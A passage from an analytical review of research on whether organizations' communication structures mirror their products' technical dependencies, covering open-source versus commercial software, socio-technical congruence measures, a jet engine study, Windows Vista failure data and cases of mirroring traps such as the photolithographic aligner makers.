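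If limits on communication cause modularity, a manager who wants a modular product could get one by separating people. If volunteers are just drawn to modular programs, separating people would not make a program more modular and might lead to more mistakes. Developers can also change a program's structure deliberately. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, a 2006 paper by the same three researchers, compared Linux with the Mozilla web browser and followed a purposeful redesign of Mozilla.

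The matched-pair study can't settle whether communication explains the difference in structure, partly because it contains no data on communication. MacCormack and colleagues counted the contributors to the open-source programs and used their email addresses to estimate how many organizations and countries they came from. For the company programs, they relied on published histories and conversations with developers. Presumably a handful of programmers in one office talk more than 515 Linux contributors in 54 countries, but the two groups also differ in goals, membership and authority, and the researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate these factors. The difference in goals could explain the result on its own. A company that wants speed and a community that wants newcomers might choose different structures even if their members talked equally often.

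Open-source projects also often start once a type of product is mature, so their programmers can learn from earlier products. The version of MyBooks in the study dates from the early 1990s, while the GnuCash project began in 1997. Linux and Solaris are a fairer comparison because both appeared in the early 1990s and drew on the older Unix system. They still differ by a factor of three. However, MacCormack and colleagues matched programs by type and size without checking that they did the same things.

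Other studies have looked at whether the organization shapes the product or the product shapes the organization. Peng (2009), in *Do Modular Products Lead to Modular Organizations?*, found that open-source projects whose products had more modules also had more modular organizations, and interpreted this as the product shaping the organization. *Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems* tested both directions in its 50 open-source projects, by checking whether past changes in developers' activity (their work on the code, not their conversation) helped to predict later changes in the program's structure, and vice versa. Early in a project, activity predicted structure better than structure predicted activity. In mature projects the two were nearly equal. This would fit the paper's proposal about mature projects, but the result depends on where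 the line between early and mature is drawn. It holds at 20%, 33% or 50%, and weakens or reverses at 25% or 40%.

### Larger samples and other measures

MacCormack and colleagues called for larger tests. The closest to what they asked for is a study by Mo and colleagues of 108 open-source programs, picked at random from a public directory, and 21 commercial programs from six industrial partners. The average propagation cost was 20% for the open-source programs and 21% for the commercial ones. The highest, 72%, was for an open-source program.

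Mo and colleagues also used their own measure, the decoupling level, which is higher when a program consists of small modules that programmers can replace independently. It averaged 60% for open source and 54% for commercial software, a small difference in the direction the matched pairs would suggest.

This is good evidence against the common belief that open-source software is generally much more modular. It is weaker evidence against the mirroring hypothesis, because an open-source license doesn't make an organization loosely coupled. The three open-source programs with the lowest decoupling levels had only three active developers each in the previous year. The mirroring hypothesis would predict this, though Mo and colleagues point out that tangled code might have kept other developers away, or that finished programs might not need many. They also didn't match programs by job or size,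 even though 70% of programs with more than 1,000 files had a propagation cost below 20%, compared with about 48% of smaller ones.

Two earlier comparisons also found little difference. *An empirical study of open-source and closed-source software products* (Paulson, Succi and Eberlein, 2004) compared an even smaller sample, three programs of each kind, and found no support for the idea that open-source projects are more modular. *A Tale of Four Kernels* (Spinellis, 2008) compared the cores of two open-source operating systems, Linux and FreeBSD, with those of Solaris and Windows, which companies had developed. Spinellis chose about fifty measures of code quality before collecting any data, and found that the four systems scored similarly overall. He concluded that the requirements of the job determine a program's structure "first and foremost", and that the influence of the development process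 is "marginal, if any".

Both studies include Linux and Solaris, but their findings can both be true because they measure different things. Most of Spinellis's measures concern what happens inside a file or function, such as how deeply the code is nested or how many comments it has, and none follows chains of dependencies from file to file. Linux and Solaris could easily have equally tidy files and very different connections between them. His measure of global variables is more relevant to those connections, because any part of a program can use these pieces of data, and relying on them ties distant parts together. Linux relied on them least of the four systems and FreeBSD most, though both are open source. The two projects also had very different communication structures, even though both count as "loosely coupled". Spinellis describes Linux as a pyramid, in which thousands of contributors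 send their work to about 560 maintainers and Torvalds has the final say. FreeBSD had no such hierarchy, only about 220 people who could all change the code directly.

The choice of measure can change the result, so any single comparison is shaky. Mo and colleagues followed one commercial product through 29 versions and asked its architects what had happened during that time. Between two versions, at the start of a period when the developers knowingly cut corners to meet deadlines, the decoupling level fell from 78% to 68%, which suggests the design got worse. But propagation cost also fell, from 11% to 8%, which would normally count as an improvement.

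Researchers still use propagation cost despite this. In 2025, *Understanding Architectural Complexity, Maintenance Burden, and Developer Sentiment* applied it, together with the decoupling level, to more than 1,200 projects at Google and compared the results with maintenance work and 7,200 survey responses. Because all of those projects come from one company, they provide little evidence about different kinds of organization.

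*Software Coupling Metrics An Industrial Evaluation at Cadmatic* (2026) compared three ways of measuring how parts of a company's software are connected: by links in the code (structural coupling), by how often the parts change together (logical coupling), and by the people who work on them (organizational coupling). Logical and organizational coupling were strongly correlated, but structural coupling was only weakly correlated with either. The matched-pair study measured only structural coupling. Cadmatic is one company and may not be typical, but if it is, such studies could be measuring the kind of coupling that least reflects the organization's influence.

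Studying a single product over time avoids many of the problems with comparing companies and volunteers, because the firm stays the same. *Why do product and organizational architectures misalign* followed an enterprise program through 13 versions over 60 months, looking for dependencies between modules with no matching tie between the people responsible. These were more common when engineers worked in different places and when their tasks were routine. So distance did not simply make the product more modular, as the matched pairs might lead us to expect it would, because some dependencies remained without the matching ties between people.

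## Whether communication that matches dependencies gives better products

The missing ties in that enterprise program are a problem only if the work suffers without them. The "will (or should)" in the mirroring hypothesis covers two separate claims. The descriptive claim is that people's ties mostly match the technical dependencies, and the normative claim is that a match speeds up the work or improves the product. Either could be true without the other, since firms might match their communication to their products out of habit and gain nothing, or a match might help a great deal while few firms manage it.

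Testing this claim requires measuring both how well communication matches the dependencies and how the work turned out. The comparison of open-source and company programs included neither measurement.

### Working out who needs to talk

In *Identification of coordination requirements* (2006), Cataldo, Wagstrom, Herbsleb and Kathleen Carley proposed a way to calculate from a project's records which pairs of members needed to coordinate. Congruence is the share of those pairs that did.

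The calculation starts with two tables. TA, for task assignment, has a row for each person and a column for each file, and shows who changed what. TD, for task dependency, has a row and a column for each file, and shows how strongly the files depend on each other. The coordination requirements are

CR = TA × TD × TA^T,

where TA^T is TA with its rows and columns swapped. For two people i and j, this adds up, over every pair of files k and l,

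(i's work on k) × (dependency between k and l) × (j's work on l).

The result is above zero if something i changed depends on something j changed. A further table, CA, shows who actually coordinated, and

congruence = (pairs above zero in both CR and CA) / (pairs above zero in CR).

Suppose four programmers work on the online shop. Ana changes the basket, Ben changes the price table, Carla changes the shipping rates, and Dan changes both the shipping rates and the search box. According to the shop's records, people have changed the basket and the price table together three times, the basket and the shipping rates twice, and the price table and the search box four times. They have changed the shipping rates five times in all. Ben has talked to each of the others, but the others haven't talked to one another.

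| Pair | Why they might need to coordinate | Entry in CR | Talked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | basket and price table | 3 | yes |
| Ana and Carla | basket and shipping rates | 2 | no |
| Ana and Dan | basket and shipping rates | 2 | no |
| Ben and Carla | no reason | 0 | yes |
| Ben and Dan | price table and search box | 4 | yes |
| Carla and Dan | both change the shipping rates | 5 | no |

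Five pairs needed to coordinate and two of them talked, so congruence is 40%. Ben and Carla also talked, but they didn't need to coordinate, so their conversation doesn't affect the score. A group in which everybody talks to everybody scores 100%, even if many of those conversations waste time. The formula only checks whether an entry is above zero, so Carla and Dan, who are editing the same file without speaking, count no more than Ana and Carla.

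The owner could raise congruence by getting more people to talk or by changing who does what. If Carla took over the shipping rates completely, Dan would no longer need to coordinate with her or Ana. Two of the three pairs that still need to coordinate already talk, so congruence would rise to 67% without any new conversations.

Individuals can find it hard to relate all this to their own behavior, so Wagstrom and Herbsleb, in *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence*, proposed calculating the figure for each person. In the shop, Ben has talked to everyone he needed to, while Carla hasn't talked to any of the people she needed to.

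The example counts two files as dependent if people have changed them together, which programmers call a logical dependency. This catches dependencies that the code doesn't show, such as the one between the shop's flat shipping fee and its table of rates, which sometimes change together although no code connects them. Cataldo and Herbsleb (2013), in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, report that logical dependencies predicted the need to coordinate significantly better than links in the code did. But a team that often bundles unrelated changes together will make unrelated files look dependent, so this measure of the product partly measures the organization too.

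### Two software projects

Cataldo and Herbsleb tested congruence on two large projects. In project A, a young company with 114 developers at three sites in North America made a data storage product. The data cover 39 months and 8,257 modification requests, units of work such as fixing a defect or adding a feature. In project B, 380 developers at eight sites in Europe and India made software built into cars, and the data cover 65 months and 4,170 requests. Project B was a replication, since earlier work had already reported the results on speed for project A.

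For both projects, the researchers counted two people as coordinated if they were on the same team (structural congruence) or worked at the same site (geographical congruence). For project A, they could also see whether two people had both commented on a request and whether they had discussed it in the company's chat channels. Three raters who didn't know the research questions read the chat logs.

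Requests with higher congruence took less time in both projects and on every measure, after controlling for the size of the change, the team's workload, the developers' experience and whether they worked at different sites. Each kind of congruence had a fairly small effect by itself. Together, they were the second most important factor in shortening the work in project A and the third in project B, behind various kinds of experience.

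The result for structural congruence is the hardest to interpret. Two members of a team count as coordinated even if they never speak, so a request scores 100% whenever all the people whose work it ties together are on one team. The measure is therefore a test of how the company divided the work. Requests that fall within one team may go faster because they are simpler, and the number of files changed is only a rough guide to how hard a change was.

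The chat and comment measures come closer to testing communication, and their likely bias is in the opposite direction. People have more time to comment and chat about a request that takes weeks, which should make slow requests look more congruent. Cataldo and Herbsleb still found that the more congruent requests were faster, so I would give these two results more weight, though they come from one company.

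They also looked at whether developers later had to change a file to fix a defect found in the field. For project B, they used defects found in system testing, because the company went to great lengths to keep defects out of finished cars, where they can lead to recalls. In project A, a file's estimated probability of such a defect was 18.6% lower at the highest structural congruence they observed (42%) than at the lowest (16%). In project B, it was only 7.6% lower at 89% congruence than at 1%. Working at the same site had no detectable effect on failures in project A.

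How the files depended on each other made a much bigger difference. One control variable was clustering, the extent to which the files connected to a given file are also connected to one another. In project A, the estimated probability of a defect was 0.88 at the lowest clustering and 0.25 at the highest. If these associations are causal, a manager with a limited budget might do better to spend it on restructuring the dependencies between files than on getting more people to talk.

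Congruence is also hard to keep high because coordination needs change from month to month. In an average month, each engineer in project A had about 27 coordination needs, three of them new since the month before. In project B, each had about 26, five of them new. Many of the new needs crossed team boundaries. Structural congruence fell over the life of both projects, which suggests that dividing a program among teams once, at the start, works less well as the program ages.

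In project A, 18 of the 114 developers made half of all the changes. These 18 took on more work that crossed team boundaries and, unlike the other developers, became good over time at reaching the right people through chat and comments. Perhaps talking to the right people made them productive, or perhaps able developers both write more code and know whom to ask. The model controls for experience, which helps separate these explanations, but it doesn't control for ability.

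### One jet engine

Software records show who changed which file but only fragments of conversations. In *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004) asked people directly about their conversations. They studied the design of the PW4098, a large Pratt & Whitney aircraft engine with 54 components, each designed by a separate team.

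The researchers first asked experts on the engine's design whether each component constrained the shape of any other or passed it force, material, energy or signals, and how much this mattered. The experts identified 569 interfaces, which the researchers classed as strong (250) or weak (319). The researchers then asked each team which other teams it had gone to for technical information, and found 423 interactions. Both interfaces and interactions have a direction, since team X may need information from team Y but not the reverse. There are therefore 54 × 53 = 2,862 ordered pairs in which an interface and an interaction could match or fail to match.

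| | Team asked the other team | Team did not ask | Share without an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong interface | 180 | 70 | 28% |
| Weak interface | 169 | 150 | 47% |
| No interface | 74 | 2,219 | 97% |

The lists of component interfaces and team interactions agree for 90% of pairs, but mostly because most components don't touch and most teams didn't talk. By the measure that Cataldo and Herbsleb used, congruence was 61%, because 349 of the 569 known interfaces had a matching team interaction. If the teams had spread their 423 interactions at random, we would expect about 15%. This is good support for the descriptive claim, although more than a third of the known interfaces had no matching conversation.

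The mismatches were concentrated at the boundaries between groups of teams. Pratt & Whitney had divided the engine into eight systems, such as the fan and the low-pressure turbine, and had grouped the teams the same way. For 52% of the interfaces between systems, the teams did not interact. This was better than Sosa and colleagues expected, given how strongly both interfaces and conversations cluster inside groups. But teams were no more likely to discuss strong interfaces across boundaries than weak ones, once the researchers had allowed for the general pattern. In follow-up interviews, engineers explained that they had mistaken many of the strong interfaces for weak ones.

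Some of the unmatched interfaces were probably harmless, because teams within a group often learned what they needed through a third team that talked to both, as the shop's checkout team could learn about shipping from the catalogue team. But two major setbacks in the program came from strong interfaces between systems whose teams hadn't talked. One damaged hardware in early tests, so the company had to redesign parts and rebuild the test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component, and nobody noticed until the first engines were in service.

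Pratt & Whitney had tried to prevent this by requiring teams to regularly update a document that listed what each part required of the others. In those two cases, the teams kept to the document and saw no need to meet. A meeting would have revealed that the document left out some of the loads on the parts. This fits the argument that a specification can replace a conversation only for what its writers foresaw.

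The 74 interactions without a known interface were mostly beneficial. Some teams found interfaces that the experts had missed, drawing on their experience with earlier engines. For example, a turbine team realized it had to ask a fan team about a test that would send high loads through the whole engine. A firm that let teams talk only across known interfaces would have missed these. Pratt & Whitney later set up teams to handle some of the newly found interfaces in its next engine.

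Still, this is weak evidence that matching communication to dependencies gives better products. Sosa and colleagues called their study descriptive and declined to draw prescriptions from it. They traced major setbacks to missing conversations at only two of the seventy strong interfaces where teams didn't talk directly, and they didn't check how often teams that did talk ran into trouble. Missing a weak interface usually reduced performance or durability only slightly, though even that can become expensive over a service life of 25 to 30 years.

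### Windows Vista and its organization chart

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) studied a far larger sample, the 3,404 binaries (separate files of machine code) that make up Microsoft's Windows Vista. They tried to predict which binaries would fail most in the six months after release, using only facts about the people who had worked on them.

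They used eight measures. Three are counts: how many engineers had edited the binary, how many of those had since left the company, and how often anyone had edited it. The other five depend on Microsoft's management tree. The researchers looked for the manager whose people had made at least 75% of the edits, and recorded

- how far down the tree that manager was,
- how large the manager's group was compared with the wider organization,
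- what share of the edits came from the organization that owned the binary,
- what share of the engineers who edited it reported to that manager, and
- how many organizations had each made more than 10% of the edits.

They fitted a model to a random two-thirds of the binaries, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this 50 times. They did the same with five sets of more traditional measures. Precision is the share of flagged binaries that were prone to failure, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

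| Model built from | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| How much of the code the tests ran | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

For every 100 failure-prone binaries, the organizational model would miss 16 and raise about 13 false alarms. The next-best model, based on code changes, would miss 20 and raise about 22 false alarms. O'Reilly's *Organizational Complexity Within Microsoft*, an excerpt from a book on software research, concludes that how people were organized is a better guide to a program's bugs than its code is.

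That claim goes too far. One of the eight "organizational" measures, the number of edits, also appears in the model based on code changes. Another, the number of engineers, partly reflects the job itself, because more people work on a binary that is difficult or in trouble. A good predictor need not be a cause, so moving a binary from five departments to one might not make it fail less.

Binaries failed more when they had many authors spread across the organization. We would expect this if poor communication causes failures. But none of the study's eight measures records who talked to whom or which binaries depend on which, so the study didn't test whether communication matched dependencies.

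*Putting it All Together* comes closer to testing the match between communication and dependencies by combining two networks, one showing who contributed to which component and the other showing which components depend on each other. On Vista and six releases of Eclipse, a programming tool, the combined network predicted failures as well as or better than earlier methods that used only one kind of information. In some of the Eclipse tests, the model learned from one release and predicted failures in the next, which is harder than predicting failures in other parts of the same product. However, people who contribute to related components don't necessarily discuss them.

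### The same product, divided by distance

*Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) also used Vista, to test whether binaries built across several sites failed more often. Vista's developers worked in 59 buildings on three continents. Bird and colleagues classed each binary by the smallest area, such as a building, a campus or a continent, that accounted for at least 75% of its edits. By this measure, about 68% of the binaries came from a single building and about 6% were spread across the world.

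Binaries built across different regions had 9.2% more failures than the others. When Bird and colleagues adjusted for the number of developers, the difference shrank to 4.6% and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Binaries built on several continents had slightly fewer failures than those built in one building, but this difference was also not significant after the same adjustment. To check whether managers had given remote sites the easier work, the researchers compared the binaries' size, complexity, dependencies and rate of change, and found almost no difference.

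The smaller figure may not be the right one. If splitting a binary between sites draws in more people, those extra people are part of the harm that distance does, and adjusting for them hides that part. Even 9.2% is small, though, at about one extra failure in a binary that would otherwise have had ten.

Bird and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the first study, explain that organization could matter much more than distance on the same product because engineers at Microsoft could work far apart without being separated in the organization. Engineers at different sites often had the same direct manager, and no executive in India managed all the engineers there. Experienced employees, many of them originally from India, had moved from the United States to the Indian site early in the project. People at the various sites held daily status calls at awkward hours, used the same tools and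 worked to the same release date. Each binary also had a clear owner.

On this account, the two results are consistent because communication followed the management tree, so a team split between Redmond and Hyderabad could be closer, in Conway's sense, than two departments on one campus. The explanation is plausible, but Bird and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that these practices caused the result.

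Some of the apparent predictive power of Microsoft's organization chart may simply reflect the number of engineers. The earlier study included this number among its eight measures and didn't report how well the other seven would have done without it. In Bird and colleagues' models, distance alone explained 2% to 4% of the variation in failures, and adding the number of developers raised this to 33%. Both studies are consistent with Brooks's much earlier argument that adding people is risky.

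Both also measure quality by failures, which Bird and colleagues define as a component's inability to perform its required functions. A binary that met its specification would count as a success even if the specification was a bad one. So even a perfect correlation between organization and failures would concern how well a product serves its aims, and wouldn't show that communication had influenced those aims.

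### Other tests, and gains that disappeared

Other research tends to support the normative claim. *The Role of Domain Knowledge and Cross-Functional Communication in Socio-Technical Coordination* summarizes earlier studies as showing that higher congruence generally goes with higher productivity and fewer failures when developers integrate their code. It adds that most of these studies cover only developers, whose activity is recorded in the code and bug reports. Analysts, testers and project managers also coordinate projects, so a project could have low measured congruence just because its conversations went through them.

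The part of congruence that comes from working in the same place has the weakest support. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) found that work spread over several sites took about two and a half times as long as similar work at one site. According to Bird and colleagues, however, the effect of distance was no longer significant after Herbsleb and Mockus controlled for factors such as the number of people involved and the size of the change. Larger changes need more people, and larger groups are more likely to be spread over several sites.

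Bird and colleagues describe two further studies that found little or no gain from developers working close together. On IBM's Jazz project, which had five sites, the number of sites involved in a piece of work correlated below 0.1 with the time it took. Spinellis found little or no relationship on FreeBSD between how far apart developers were and either their productivity or their defects. Ramasubbu and Balan's study of 42 commercial projects did find lower productivity and quality in the more dispersed ones, though good quality management greatly reduced the effect.

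These results suggest that a shared location is a poor measure of communication, at least in firms with good tools and experienced staff. This is a problem for mirroring studies that count a shared office as a communication tie. The results don't refute the normative claim, since people at different sites can talk and people in one building may not.

### What would make the case stronger

In these studies, managers and developers chose who would communicate, so communication wasn't randomly assigned, and their reasons for choosing also affect how work turns out. A well-run company may have both good communication and few defects because it hires well. Controls for size and experience reduce this problem but can't remove it.

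The records are also incomplete. Chat logs and comments omit phone calls and conversations over lunch. In project B, the company didn't authorize instant messaging and distant colleagues relied mainly on phone and email, so the researchers had only team membership and location as evidence of who communicated. The Pratt & Whitney survey covered every kind of conversation but depended on what people remembered.

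Each study also covers one or two firms, and these are unusual. Microsoft and Pratt & Whitney can afford to fly engineers between sites and maintain detailed documents about every part. A smaller firm might suffer more from distance, or it might have so few people that congruence is high without effort. Sosa and colleagues expected similar results in other firms that organize teams around the parts of a complex product, but said they would need further studies to claim this.

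Cataldo's measure has limited practical use because it depends on which files people change, and nobody knows that for certain until they have changed them. A manager can use last month's figures as a guide, but some of next month's coordination needs will be new. A high score also doesn't show that the current division of work is good, since a firm can settle on modules and teams that match each other before it understands the product.

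I think the evidence supports a modest version of the normative claim. When two people's work is interdependent, it probably goes faster and results in somewhat fewer defects if they talk about it. The best evidence comes from records of actual exchanges, such as project A's chat logs, but these also cover the narrowest samples. To find out how much of the gain communication causes, researchers would have to assign different communication networks to comparable groups and compare their performance.

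## How often mirroring is found, and when it fails or does harm

Most of the studies described so far cover one or two firms, so they don't show how common mirroring is. Colfer and Baldwin tried to find out by collecting studies in which researchers observed both technical dependencies and ties between people, and checked how well they matched.

In 2009 they searched 19 journals and an index of the computing literature for terms such as "modularity" and "division of labor". They followed up references, added studies they already knew, and read 130 works in full. They dropped 27 that lacked the data to compare dependencies with ties, leaving 103. A second search in 2015 added 39, for a total of 142. They excluded experiments and simulations, so the review can't be used to tell whether communication causes the gains described in the previous section.

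Colfer and Baldwin then split the studies by the question each one asked. The 68 descriptive studies asked whether dependencies and ties matched, and the 74 normative studies asked how well matched and unmatched organizations performed. They judged whether each descriptive study had found strong mirroring, partial mirroring or none:

| Descriptive studies of | Number | Mirroring | Partial | None |
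|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Single firms | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| What firms know | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **All firms and industries** | 50 | 35 (70%) | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) |
| **Open collaborative projects** | 18 | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) | 10 (56%) |

Mirroring is clearly common in firms and much less common in open collaborative projects, where people choose their own tasks and share their work freely, as in open-source software. The 70% figure is only a rough guide to how often firms mirror, because a study of one company counts as much as a study of hundreds, and Colfer and Baldwin acknowledge that their classification was subjective. More than half of the sample also comes from software, cars, semiconductors and computers.

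Under Conway's law, the organization shapes the product, but Colfer and Baldwin counted a match whichever side had caused it, so the 70% doesn't measure support for the law either. In all seven industry studies, the influence ran the other way. The product became more modular first, and the industry then broke up into specialized firms, as the computer industry did after IBM introduced its System/360, the first modular computer system.

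### Why the success figures mislead

The normative studies of firms reported these outcomes:

| Organization | Performed well | Performed poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 21 | 6 |
| Partially mirrored | 20 | 0 |
| Unmirrored | 13 | 10 |

The outcomes add up to 70, but Colfer and Baldwin count only 64 studies, so the categories must overlap. Counting six studies twice would also explain the total of 74 normative studies, since 64 plus the four studies of open projects is only 68.

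The rows' figures of 78%, 100% and 57% may not be the true success rates, because management researchers often look for good practice in firms that are already successful. Colfer and Baldwin warn that successes outnumber failures in their sample by three to one. The 100% for partial mirroring is especially doubtful, since firms that tried it and failed may have attracted no researchers. If researchers favored successful firms to the same degree whatever their structure, mirrored firms would still come out ahead of unmirrored ones, but nobody knows whether they did.

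### Mirroring saves attention

Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring as a way for organizations to save scarce attention. Problems tend to arise where one part of a product depends on another, so a firm gets the most from its meetings if the people who make those parts talk to each other and everyone else gets on with their work. Nobody has to plan this. In the online shop, the people who make the basket and the price table will start calling each other if their parts keep clashing, and will probably stop if the clashes do. When a product is simple enough for one person to understand, mirroring saves little attention and isn't needed.

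This explanation also suggests when mirroring should fail. Mirroring saves attention only if people know where the dependencies are. If a firm has missed some of them, or if a new design creates others, its people will talk to each other about the wrong things. People also have less reason to save attention if technology makes it very easy to see and change each other's work.

### Firms that know more than they make

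One way to guard against missed dependencies is partial mirroring, in which contributors know about more of the product than they work on. Colfer and Baldwin trace the idea to a 2001 study of aircraft engines by Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt. Many firms contribute to an engine, and most of the tasks are divided along the boundaries between its modules. However, the firm responsible for the whole engine needs technical knowledge well beyond the parts it builds itself, because it has to coordinate all its suppliers.

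Sorkun (2016), in *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Product Modularity and Organizational Modularity*, summarizes several reasons from other research why a specification can't easily replace this knowledge. The technologies inside a complex product improve at different rates, so a firm that has forgotten how an outsourced part works may be unable to plan the next version or diagnose faults in the current one. Some properties, such as a car's speed, also depend on many components, even if each has its own function and supplier.

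Partial mirroring costs more than strict mirroring, because the firm pays for knowledge that it doesn't use every day. The shop's owner might hire someone who understands all three teams' work without doing any of it. This person would seem like a luxury for most of the year, but they might notice that the basket can't look up a parcel's weight.

### Dividing the work too early

During the 1990s and early 2000s, several car makers tried to hand the design and testing of whole modules to their suppliers, hoping to lower labor costs and speed up innovation. Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae (2015) found that car makers such as Ford, Chrysler, Fiat and Hyundai led the attempts to transform their industry.

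Ford tried to make its cars modular quickly and failed. *Modularity-as-Property, Modularization-as-Process, and 'Modularity'-as-Frame* (MacDuffie, 2013) distinguishes modularity, a property of a design, from modularization, the process of achieving it. According to Colfer and Baldwin's account of this work, managers can't simply order that a car be modular, because engineers first have to find, study and resolve the many ways its parts affect each other. Hyundai went through this process more slowly and by 2016 appeared to be succeeding. Cars are especially hard to modularize because, as MacDuffie argues, their modules can't be designed to perform only one function each. Manufacturers choose the modules largely for ease of production.

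Chrysler had a similar problem with the windshield wipers of the Jeep Cherokee. It gave the job to an outside supplier, with explicit specifications for the interfaces. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the two firms had to start again. On the second attempt, their engineers met in person and phoned each other daily, and the design worked. Colfer and Baldwin draw on a study by Mikkola for this case. The case suggests that a written interface can replace conversation only once both sides understand it the same way, and reaching that understanding may take a lot of conversation.

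Colfer and Baldwin call this premature modularization and found ten studies of it. They count all ten as support for the mirroring hypothesis because these firms' ties did not match the true dependencies and the firms did badly. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Ford's organization, for example, matched the modular car its managers believed they had. If a firm that matches its product on paper succeeds, we call it mirrored, and if it fails, we can usually find a hidden dependency and conclude that it was never mirrored. A fair test would need someone to map the dependencies before knowing how the product turned out, as the experts on the Pratt & Whitney engine did in part.

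### The mirroring trap

A firm may understand its product well and still fail when the design changes. Henderson and Clark (1990) studied this in *Architectural Innovation* among makers of photolithographic aligners, machines used to print circuits onto silicon wafers. An aligner holds a patterned mask over the wafer and shines light through it, leaving the pattern in the wafer's light-sensitive coating. Chip makers may repeat this up to twenty times for one device, and each layer must line up precisely with the one below.

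Henderson and Clark collected development costs and sales for every aligner project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. During those years, the basic principles of the components hardly changed, but the way they had to work together changed four times. Henderson and Clark call a change of this kind an architectural innovation. Each time, a newcomer took the lead:

| Generation of aligner | Leader's share of sales | Share won by a leader of the previous generation |
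|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanning projection | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First steppers | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second steppers | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

These are shares of all sales up to 1986, when the second generation of steppers was still new, so that row could have changed later.

Their explanation starts from the same saving of attention. Suppose a company makes large ceiling fans. Once the design has settled, the company sets up a motor group and a blade group, which meet every week because their parts affect each other. The people who design the controls learn to ask about the motor's power and to ignore what it is made of. These habits contain much of what the company knows about how a fan fits together, and because they work, people stop thinking about them. Then the company decides to make small portable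 fans, whose parts are much the same but interact differently. The motor and blade groups keep meeting every week, and they may realize only after a product fails that they have been discussing the wrong things.

#### What happened at Kasper

Kasper Instruments was a small, profitable firm that in 1973 supplied about half the market for contact aligners. These press the mask against the wafer, which is simple and quick but can damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. A proximity aligner avoids both problems by holding the mask slightly away from the wafer.

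Kasper was the first to offer a gap between mask and wafer during exposure, in 1973, as an extra feature on a contact aligner. This gave the mechanism that sets the gap a completely different job. In a contact aligner, it only has to separate the mask and wafer while the operator lines them up. They touch during the exposure, so they are parallel even if the mechanism is inaccurate. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to hold the mask exactly parallel to the wafer, and exactly the right distance from it, while the light is on. How well it does this depends as much on how it connects to the rest of the machine as on its own design.

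Kasper treated the proximity aligner as a routine extension of its product line and only slightly modified the old mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, the firm blamed errors in their wafer processing, which had been the main cause of trouble with contact aligners. When Canon released a proximity aligner with a redesigned mechanism, a team at Kasper evaluated it by the criteria Kasper used for its own machines and called it "merely a copy". Nearly half of the aligners Kasper sold from 1974 onward could work in proximity mode, but customers rarely used it. Sales fell until the firm left the industry in 1981.

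The next two leaders made similar mistakes. Perkin-Elmer's engineers accurately forecast how each component of the rival stepper would improve, but not how much the components would gain from one another. GCA also called the machine made by its successor, Nikon, a copy. GCA's engineers worked in departments organized by component, and the channels between departments followed the design of the first-generation stepper. Nikon had changed how the optical system fitted in with the rest of the machine, and few people at GCA were responsible for understanding such connections.

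#### How much the case shows

The GCA story is good evidence for Conway's law, since the firm's existing communication channels limited what it could design. It is also good evidence that mirroring shouldn't be a goal in itself, because the match between GCA's departments and its old product was one reason the company lost the market.

The evidence on communication is thinner for the other firms. Henderson and Clark say they assumed, as an approximation, that a firm's knowledge and information processing come to mirror its product. At Kasper, they mainly describe which facts the engineers thought worth checking. Kasper also had trouble with automatic alignment and large-scale manufacturing, and its top management changed several times in the late 1970s. The people interviewed in 1987 and 1988 already knew which designs had won, so they could easily have remembered a rival's good idea as obvious.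 Still, in nearly every case the losing firm had invested heavily in the new generation, so a lack of money or interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Kasper's evaluation of Canon's machine bears more on an organization's aims than most mirroring research does, because the firm's experience affected what it counted as a good design. But Kasper wanted an accurate aligner that customers would buy throughout, and was wrong about how to make one.

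Colfer and Baldwin found four more studies of this trap. In US construction, for example, the trades work in separate firms that match current building practice, and the industry has been unable to adopt innovations that require those firms to coordinate. In another study, relying on ties that had developed around an earlier technology led to design flaws that grounded two fleets of aircraft.

### When the exception depends on which tie you count

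Thirteen of the firm outcomes in the review involve unmirrored organizations that did well. In nine of these, firms worked closely with other firms on highly interdependent products under relational contracts, which are long-term understandings that hold because each side expects to gain from continuing. Toyota, Honda and Nissan, for example, taught their suppliers the methods they used themselves and agreed with them on clear rules for sharing the savings.

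These cases are exceptions to mirroring only if a tie means a shared employer. The engineers talked to each other a great deal about parts that depended on one another, so most of the cases look well mirrored by Conway's definition, which is about communication. They show that people can coordinate without a shared employer, although Colfer and Baldwin point out that the partners had strong shared reasons to cooperate, such as wanting to build an aircraft or a scientific instrument that none of them could build alone.

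In the other four cases, a close-knit team inside one firm deliberately made a modular product. Black & Decker developed a common set of components for a wide range of power tools, Sony did something similar with the Walkman, and Netscape redesigned the Mozilla browser. Colfer and Baldwin say that these cases contradict Conway's prediction. The cases contradict the popular version of the law but not Conway's argument about interfaces, which allows people who communicate to leave their parts unconnected. Black & Decker's platform took intense effort across several departments, so communication may have been what made the modular design possible.

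### How open projects manage without direct ties

Ten of the 18 descriptive studies of open collaborative projects found no mirroring. Colfer and Baldwin considered one of the ten flawed. In five of the others, temporary groups worked closely together in short bursts, and in the remaining four, the main developers contributed to many modules.

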